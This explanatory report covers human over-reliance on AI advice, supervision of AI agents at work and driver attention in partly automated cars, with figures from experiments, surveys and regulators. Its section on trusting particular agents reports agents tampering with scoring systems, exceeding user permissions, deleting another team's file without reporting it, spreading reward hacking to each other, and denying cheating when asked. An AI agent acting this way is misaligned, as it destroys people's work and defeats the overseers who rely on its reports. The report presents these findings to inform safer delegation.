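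### What reducing over-reliance costs

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs in one experiment. The researchers asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers chose advice that was right about half the time.

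One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the uncertain words highlighted. The fourth group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating the answer. The table gives the results for the logic questions where people's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is d′, the measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong, calculated from the other two columns.

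| Design | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

With the highlighting and with the unstated answer, people rejected wrong advice more often. They also seemed to accept right advice less often, though those drops could be due to chance. Only the reminder significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice. This is weak evidence in its favour, because there were only two logic questions, the researchers made many comparisons, and the reminder brought no such improvement on the jars. None of the designs significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

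Whether greater caution pays depends on who is right when the person and the system disagree. Let G be the number of disagreements where the system is right and B the number where the person is right. If a design changes the acceptance of right advice by ΔA and the rejection of wrong advice by ΔR, then

change in right decisions = G × ΔA + B × ΔR

In the earlier example of 200 decisions, the system was right in 50 disagreements and the clerk in 20. If the rates from the logic questions carried over, highlighting would change her number of right decisions by 50 × (−0.14) + 20 × 0.18 = −3.4, so she would make about three more mistakes. Leaving the answer unstated would make almost no difference (−0.2), and the reminder would add about five right decisions. Highlighting would help only if the system were right in fewer than about 1.3 times as many disagreements as the clerk, or if accepting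 wrong advice did about twice as much harm as rejecting right advice.

As AI systems improve, G grows relative to B. A display that made people suitably cautious with a weak system may therefore do harm after an upgrade, even if people respond to it exactly as before.

Such designs can also slow people down and annoy them. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, leaving the answer unstated nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to the time they had spent on their own first estimate. Many seem to have decided that the calculation was not worth doing. They accepted 67% of good advice about the jars, compared with 91% in the group that saw plain advice, counting any move towards the advice as acceptance. People rated all three designs as less helpful than plain advice, and those who saw the highlighting also thought the advice less accurate.

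The reminder took little extra time, but people saw it only four times. Clerks who see the same sentence on every claim may soon stop reading it, an effect known as alarm fatigue. They should keep reading a warning for longer if it appears only on claims where the system is more likely to be wrong.

### Choosing and testing a design

A company could choose a design for its own clerks as follows:

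1. Run the system on several hundred old claims whose correct outcome is known, and have clerks decide the same claims without it. Compare the two for each type of claim and each level of stated confidence.
2. Send clerks the claims on which they do better. If there are none, a new display is unlikely to make the decisions more accurate than the system's own.
3. Measure how much right and wrong advice clerks accept on the claims where they see it. If they reject too much good advice, don't add delays or general warnings. If they can't tell good advice from bad, start with evidence they can check quickly and warnings tied to particular claims.
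4. Randomly assign clerks to the new design or the current one. Record their decisions, the time they take and whether they find ways around the design. Don't rely on how sure they feel, because on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had chosen correctly.
5. Work out the change in right decisions from the company's own values of G and B, weighting each kind of mistake by what it costs, and subtract the cost of the clerks' extra time.
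6. Repeat the test after a few months and after every major update to the system, since clerks may have learned more about the task or stopped noticing the warnings.

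## Delegating whole tasks to AI agents at work

The claims system gives the clerk a recommendation, and nothing happens until she accepts it. Her company could instead use an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps and takes actions itself. To handle a storm damage claim, the agent might read the file, email the customer for a missing photograph, compare the repair bill with local prices, approve the claim and send the money.

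### How delegation differs from taking advice

A clerk can look at advice before deciding whether to use it, but she has to decide whether to delegate a claim before the agent has produced anything. She can base that decision only on what she knows about the agent and about claims of that kind.

Small error rates also add up over many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 40 steps right and never corrects its mistakes, it will finish only about 67% of claims without an error. Agents can often correct themselves, which raises this figure, but an early mistake such as opening the wrong policy can make every later step wrong.

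Some of an AI agent's actions take effect before anyone reviews them. A company can ignore a bad recommendation, but it may never recover a payment that an agent made by mistake. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, examined nearly a million actions by agents that run on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. But nearly half were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. An agent that pays claims, by contrast, would take irreversible actions every day.

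The output may also be too long to check in full. To check one claim, the clerk would have to read the agent's emails, its price comparison and its reasons for approval. In the checking rule, this means that each check takes more effort and she probably catches a smaller share of errors. People who delegate therefore tend to supervise in other ways, such as approving individual actions, interrupting the agent while it works, or inspecting a sample of finished tasks.

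### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

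Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. Supervising this way would fit better calibrated trust, but to show calibration the study would have to compare interruptions with Claude's mistakes, because users might be stepping in at the wrong moments.

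The change in settings alone could cause the rise in interruptions, because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Suppose users always interrupt 21% of turns with auto-approval on and 1% with it off. If they increase their use of auto-approval from 20% to 40% of turns, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% without any improvement in their judgement.

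The closest evidence for calibration comes from Anthropic's own staff, who relied on Claude Code more as it improved. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But they work for the company that makes the agent, and they may understand its limits unusually well.

Selection could also explain part of the pattern. People who dislike working with an agent may give up long before their 750th session. The figures on experience cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day or more, and such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to separate learning from selection.

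Convenience probably also affects how closely people supervise agents. In agents that run on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. If people supervised according to the risk of error, they would probably watch complex tasks more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

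### When approval becomes a habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that many users don't examine each action before approving it, so more auto-approval may not be a clear loss of oversight. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

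An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

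The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, an automatic check that replaces most of these requests. Even so, the fall over a session is what alarm fatigue would produce. A company may get little protection from requiring a clerk to approve every step of an agent's work. The clerk might do better to review the agent's plan, since that requires a single decision about something she can understand.

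### Use without trust

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The survey found that 84% used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output and 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% distrusted tools they used or planned to use, because 84% and 46% add up to 130%.

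A developer who distrusts a tool may still use it because her employer expects her to, or because checking its code is quicker than writing her own. The survey is therefore evidence that people don't have to trust a machine to work with it, but it doesn't show whether the developers used the tools well.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) asked how far people trusted the output of AI tools or agents at work, and 14,304 people answered:

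| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow's trust figures for 2025 and 2026 are not comparable, because the new answer options let people express conditional trust. Stack Overflow counts every answer that expresses some trust and reports a huge increase, from about a third to 87%. But someone who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools in 2025 could easily have said in 2026 that she trusts output she can verify.

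The most common answer hardly fits Lee and See's definition of trust, because easy verification removes most of the uncertainty. It describes relying on AI while checking its work, and checking becomes difficult when an agent does hours of work. Only 6.6% chose the answer closest to what full delegation requires.

Developers also limit what they use AI for. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. When developing with AI, 67% generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They may trust AI less with live systems, or their employers may not allow them to use it there.

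These figures describe people who chose to take part. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Stack Overflow also changed the survey's question about use in 2026, from tools in the "development process" to tools or agents in the person's "role at work", so comparisons of use between the two years are unreliable.

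### Deciding when to take a task back

Someone who delegates also has to decide when to stop delegating. *AI, Take the Wheel* tested this in the same quiz competition that produced its figures on advice. The 23 players averaged about three years of competitive quiz experience, and their teams chose AI teammates from 16 agents.

In one part of each game, a moderator read out questions whose clues went from hard to easy, and any person or AI could buzz in with an answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong answer before the end of the question lost the team 5 and shut all its members out of that question. Teams could mute an AI teammate before a game or between questions, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. Teams that left an AI unmuted let it answer for them without seeing its answer first.

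One agent buzzed early with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. In general, an agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted agents more on topics where AI did badly, such as music and spatial reasoning.

The researchers estimated what each team would have scored if it had never muted its agents. Eight of the nine teams did better by muting, and the teams captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But only 9% of muting decisions came at the best moment, while 73% came too late and 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions out of twenty.

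Teams can only partly avoid muting a weak agent late, because they have to see some wrong answers before they can know it is weak. The early decisions to mute look more like algorithm aversion, and once a team had muted an agent, it had little chance to discover that the decision was a mistake.

Muted agents still gave suggestions in another part of the game, where the players made the final decision. A team could therefore reject an agent's judgement about when to answer and still use its knowledge. Similarly, a company could stop an agent from sending payments but let it keep preparing claims.

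Quiz players found out within moments whether an answer was right. The insurance company might not discover an overpaid claim until an audit months later, after the agent had paid hundreds more claims, so the company would probably take the task back even later than the quiz teams did.

### Trusting a particular agent with a particular task

Experience with one agent may be a poor guide to another. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the system that scores the work and going beyond what the user allowed. In one case, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

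In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reported cheating rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. People who place the same trust in all AI agents, or even in all of Google's, overlook these differences.

Each rate is also an average over 25 scenarios. A rate of 8% could mean that an agent cheated in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or that it cheated occasionally in all of them. In the first case, a company could safely delegate all but two of those tasks. To know which tasks it could delegate, the company would need the results for tasks like its own.

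The same agent can cheat at different rates on the same task, depending on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that used six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that tests a single agent may therefore learn little about how a team of agents will behave.

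Asking the agent what it did is a weak check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. The clerk needs evidence from outside the agent's report, such as bank records of what it paid.

### Delegating in stages

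*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can deliberately choose how much an agent may do alone, however capable it is. A company can therefore start with close supervision and relax it as evidence of the agent's reliability builds up.

Utah began a pilot of this kind in October 2026. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments under three stages of review:

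1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice. The move to the second stage matters because from then on a mistake can reach a patient before a physician sees it.

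Suppose the physician finds no errors in the first 100 cases. The AI's true error rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 100 cases this is about 3%, and for 500 it is about 0.6%. The limit rises if the physician finds errors:

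| Errors found | Highest plausible rate after 100 cases | Highest plausible rate after 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 1.3% |

Whether 3% is low enough to stop approving prescriptions in advance depends on how much harm the errors cause. It might be acceptable if the errors result in creams that don't work, but not if they result in severe reactions. Rare, serious errors are also hard to find by counting. If the AI makes one such error in every 1,000 cases on average, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 cases will contain none.

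The calculation assumes that the physician notices every error. If she catches only 60%, a clean record is consistent with a true error rate as high as about 5% after 100 cases and 1% after 500. Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to worry, since its testers approved most of the dangerous commands and did worse as they approved more. A physician reviewing prescriptions has more training and more at stake, but she may also become less careful after a long run of good ones. The state could test this by adding a few wrong prescriptions to her queue, without sending them to patients. Some errors may also become apparent only after review, such as when a treatment fails weeks later.

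The formula also assumes that each patient is drawn independently and at random from the same group. If 2% of patients have a rare skin condition that looks like acne, the first 500 will include only about ten with it. Even with no errors in those ten cases, the error rate for that condition could be as high as 26%. If the pilot later attracts patients with more complicated problems, the early record will be of little use for estimating the error rate among them.

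Evidence about an old version of the AI may also not apply to a new one, which could be better on average but worse at something the old version did well. The safest rule is to restart the count after every major update, or at least to go back to reviewing every case for a while.

Weekly samples are meant to catch such changes, but small samples catch them slowly. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and notices every error. If the AI's error rate jumps to 5%, she has a 64% chance of seeing an error in the first week. If it rises to only 1%, the chance is 18%, and she would need about 15 weeks of checks to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

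The insurance company could decide how many claims to check based on the error rate it is willing to accept. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 1% of claims wrong, clerks would have to check about 300 in a row without finding an error. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would have to check about 3,000. They would need separate counts for ordinary houses and old buildings. The company could also make the agent wait a day before sending any payment, so that a clerk who checks its work afterwards can still stop the payment.

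## Keeping drivers attentive in partly automated cars

The driver of a partly automated car may have only a few seconds to correct one of the car's mistakes, whereas an insurance company can hold an AI agent's payments for a day so that a clerk has time to stop a wrong one. Supervising the car also gets harder as the automation improves, because drivers have less to do and see fewer mistakes.

### How reliable automation leads to overtrust

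Suppose a car's automation fails once every 10,000 miles on average, and a driver uses it for 1,000 miles a month. She has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure in the first month and a 55% chance of seeing none in the first six months. Watching the road never seems to make a difference, so she starts to glance at her phone, and when nothing goes wrong, the glances get longer. When the automation fails, she has to look up, work out what is happening and put her hands on the wheel before she can steer or brake.

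A driver's good experience with a car is weaker evidence of its reliability than it feels. By the 3/n rule for records with no failures, 6,000 clean miles are still consistent with one failure every 2,000 miles. Failures that few drivers see can still be common across all drivers. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports 1.28 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, the company's most advanced driver-assistance system. If each subscriber drove 1,000 miles a month with a system that failed every 10,000 miles, there would be about 128,000 failures a month.

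More reliable automation can lead to more crashes if it makes drivers less attentive. Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 miles and drivers miss one failure in 100. If every missed failure causes a crash, drivers crash once every 100,000 miles. An update then makes failures ten times rarer, but drivers watch less and miss 20 in 100. They now crash once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

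### Distance covered during a takeover

At 108 km/h (67 mph), a car travels 30 metres every second. Once the driver brakes hard on a dry road, slowing at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels another 64 metres before it stops. Suppose a broken-down lorry comes into view 150 metres ahead, five seconds away, and the automation doesn't react.

| Time before the driver brakes | Distance covered by then | Result |
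|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 60 m | Stops 26 m short |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | Hits the lorry at 28 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 120 m | Hits the lorry at 79 km/h |
| 5 seconds | 150 m | Hits the lorry at 108 km/h |

A driver who is already watching the road can brake within the first two seconds, but one who is reading a message may not. If the lorry came into view only two seconds away, instant braking would not prevent the crash but would cut the speed at impact to 28 km/h.

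### How drivers change over several weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has studied how drivers behave as they get used to partial automation. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car in the centre of its lane.

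The longer the volunteers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or use a phone. According to Reagan, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020), drivers became more than twice as likely to seem disengaged over the month. Once they were used to the system, driving with neither hand on the wheel was over 12 times as likely as in manual driving. The study estimated odds, so that figure may overstate the difference in probability. For example, if drivers had both hands off 10% of the time in manual driving, 12 times the odds would mean 57% of the time with Pilot Assist.

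Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people using it in a Range Rover Evoque looked at or picked up their phones more often than when driving manually, and did so increasingly over time. But they did not text more as they got used to it, and they were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel. Having to steer may keep drivers involved, although the groups were small and drove different cars.

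*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* covered groups of 10, 10 and 9 Volvo drivers. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Volvo's Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first.

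The third group drove after Volvo had updated both the lane centring and the attention reminders. These drivers did not become more distracted over the month, but throughout it they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers could not tell whether the updates had any effect, partly because they had also begun to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways.

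Surveys suggest that many owners expect too much of these cars. In a 2022 IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPilot Assist said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three systems need constant supervision. The owners had chosen their own cars, so the differences may reflect who buys each brand as well as how the systems are designed.

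### The Autopilot investigation and recall

Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated it after a series of crashes, some into emergency vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators excluded 377 of these, for example because another vehicle was at fault or they had too little information.

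In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. These crashes killed 14 people and injured 49. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
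| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. Investigators had data on how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

The figures leave out drivers who saw a hazard and avoided it, so they don't measure how common inattention is among people using Autopilot. But the drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's attention requirements, which shows that a driver could pass the company's checks without watching the road. NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an industry outlier because it combined weak checks on drivers with a system that people could use in too many places.

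Another 111 crashes involved confusion about which functions were on. A driver who turned the wheel far enough cancelled the automatic steering, but the cruise control stayed on. Some drivers apparently did this by accident and did not realise that they now had to steer. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the driver cancelling the automatic steering.

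Tesla filed a recall on December 12, 2023, and delivered the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,031,220 cars, of which 2,007,492 had the remedy by January 2026. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes its five parts:

1. An option to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk. With this option on, accidentally cancelling the steering also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably.
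2. Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway.
3. Closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on.
4. A one-week suspension for drivers whose inattention repeatedly forces Autopilot to switch off.
5. Larger and higher warnings on the screen of the Model 3 and Model Y.

NHTSA soon opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, after finding 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. This number doesn't show whether crashes became rarer, because we don't know how far those cars had driven. But the agency also doubted the remedy itself, since the single-pull option was off by default in cars already on the road and drivers could change the setting while driving. Testers who covered the camera inside the car found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began.

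### The Benavides verdict

Courts have also had to decide how much responsibility a carmaker bears for a driver's overtrust. On April 25, 2019, in Key Largo, Florida, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S with Autopilot on and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

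McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely but testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Tesla argued that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. If so, he was relying on a function he had disabled.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. The Benavides case was the first in which the victim was outside the car. Stempel's *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (2025) reports Judge Beth Bloom's ruling that the admission by McGee, the driver, did not automatically make him solely responsible. She let a failure-to-warn claim proceed, partly because owners might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in the touchscreen manual, but dismissed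 the claims of manufacturing defects and negligent misrepresentation.

WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, describes two questions at the trial. One was whether Autopilot's design was defective because it let drivers use the system in unsafe conditions and monitored them poorly. The other was whether Tesla's marketing had suggested abilities the system lacked, which could justify punitive damages.

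In August 2025, the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault, according to the Chinese news site iFeng (2026). It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages for them to share (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. Tesla asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that references to chief executive Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot had misled the jury (Electrek, 2026). Bloom refused in February 2026.

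The case then went to a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn it, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. This limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

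### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving also handles city streets, turns and traffic lights. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that it requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. By March 2026, NHTSA had three open investigations into it, according to Electrek. One concerns how Tesla reports crashes.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare or airborne dust. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when their view is degraded. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect the problem, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

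On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the visibility investigation to an engineering analysis. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars and that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall.

The remaining investigation concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars drove through red lights, at least a few after stopping completely. Others moved into oncoming lanes. By December 2025, the agency had 80 reports, according to EVMagz.

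Better attention checks may not prevent these incidents. A driver whose car has stopped at a red light has little reason to expect it to move while the light is still red, and may be unable to stop it in time even if she is watching. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the car's actions leave drivers enough time to supervise it.

Reports of fatal crashes continued in late 2026. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in which a Tesla crossed a highway median and killed a man. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more found in federal records. The public records behind both reports were redacted, so outsiders can't tell what the car or the driver did.

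A driver-assistance system that was engaged during a crash did not necessarily cause it. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### Sensors, warnings and lockouts

The cheapest way to check on a driver is to measure the force on the steering wheel. To test how drivers respond to such a check, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. If Autopilot detected no force on the wheel, it showed a reminder, which drivers could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial. If they did nothing, the warnings became louder and more frequent, and finally the car slowed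 to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over a month and about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half the cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. The warnings changed the drivers' behavior. Drivers responded within about three seconds on average, and only 72 warnings escalated. The rate of escalations fell by 64% between the first and fourth weeks.

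But the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. During these reminders and in the ten seconds before and after, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. They had learned what input the sensor required. A carmaker that tracked only escalated warnings would have wrongly concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

Sixteen of the escalations ended in a lockout, and 12 of those lockouts involved the same driver. Losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip evidently did little to deter that person. The one-week suspension in Tesla's recall is a stronger penalty, but no comparable trial has tested its effect.

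Cameras that track the driver's eyes measure attention more closely than steering-wheel sensors do, and nudging the wheel isn't enough to pass their check. They still can't detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The Tesla study took place when Autopilot used only the steering-wheel sensor, so it doesn't show how much a camera would have helped. NHTSA's test with a covered camera suggests that a car also needs to respond strictly when its camera has no view of the driver. Otherwise, drivers can cover the camera and go back to nudging the wheel.

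### Shared steering and limits on use

Another approach is to let drivers share the steering. When the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPilot Assist stay on, while Autopilot and Super Cruise stop centring the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with such systems. Those whose systems allowed shared steering were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations.

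Hands-free driving probably doesn't explain this result, because each group included one system that allowed it and one that required hands on the wheel. But owners of different brands may differ in other ways, and the result reflects what they said they would do. NHTSA's investigation gives the result some further support. When drivers tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off, which the agency thought could discourage drivers from getting involved.

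Carmakers can also prevent a system from switching on where it can't operate safely, which protects people however much the driver trusts the car. If Autopilot had not worked on roads with intersections like the one in Key Largo, McGee would have had to steer the car himself. In its recall, Tesla required drivers to pay more attention on such roads but did not block Autopilot there. A limit based only on the type of road would not help with glare or dust on a highway, so a system would also need to detect conditions it can't handle.

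### Displays of the car's confidence

A display could show drivers how likely the automation is to cope with the road ahead, so they know when to pay the most attention. But they may then pay less attention the rest of the time. *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (2026), a study in *Accident Analysis & Prevention*, examines how drivers respond when such information is only sometimes accurate.

A confidence display that misses too many failures can make a driver catch fewer of them than she would without it. Suppose a driver with no display catches 70 of 100 failures. With a display, she catches every failure that follows a low-confidence signal but only 30% of the others. If the display gives a low signal before 90 of the 100 failures, she catches 93. If it does so before only 50, she catches 65. Under these assumptions, the display helps only if it signals more than about 57% of failures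 in advance.

The signal also has to come early enough. Full Self-Driving's warnings about poor visibility are a basic form of confidence information, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed they came too late or not at all. A car that can detect poor visibility early can also slow down or hand back control in time, which would depend less on the driver noticing a display.

### Names and advertising

Drivers form expectations of a system before they use it. NHTSA argued that the name of Tesla's system, "Autopilot", suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas other carmakers use words such as "assist" and "team". In a 2019 IIHS survey of about 2,000 drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot", compared with 33% or less for each of four other systems' names. Names seem to affect what people expect, but Tesla's fame may explain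 part of the difference, and the survey doesn't show that a new name would prevent crashes.

Li (2026), in *Survey reveals smart mobility trust gap*, reports on a survey, supported by the brake manufacturer Brembo, that included 1,022 mobility professionals in ten markets. Two-thirds of these professionals thought that some carmakers' advertising overstated what driver assistance can do, and 30% chose drivers misunderstanding or misusing these systems as the leading cause of road safety problems. These results are opinions and don't measure how many crashes misuse causes.

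In the United States, disputes over names and advertising have mostly gone through state regulators and the courts. California threatened to halt Tesla's sales over its marketing of Autopilot, but a headline in Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) indicates that the company avoided a halt. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* describes an attempt by Tesla drivers to sue as a group over claims that their cars could drive themselves.

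Europe and China have dealt with the issue more directly. UN Regulation No. 171, which took effect in September 2024 and applies in Europe, requires partly automated cars to monitor whether drivers are engaged. It also bars carmakers from misleading customers about what a system can do. In April 2025, shortly after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate their driver-assistance features.

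### Drivers who switch helpful systems off

Some drivers have the opposite problem and don't use systems that could protect them. When IIHS researchers checked almost 1,000 cars at dealers' service departments, front crash prevention was on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-departure warning or lane-keeping assistance was on in only 51% of the cars that had it.

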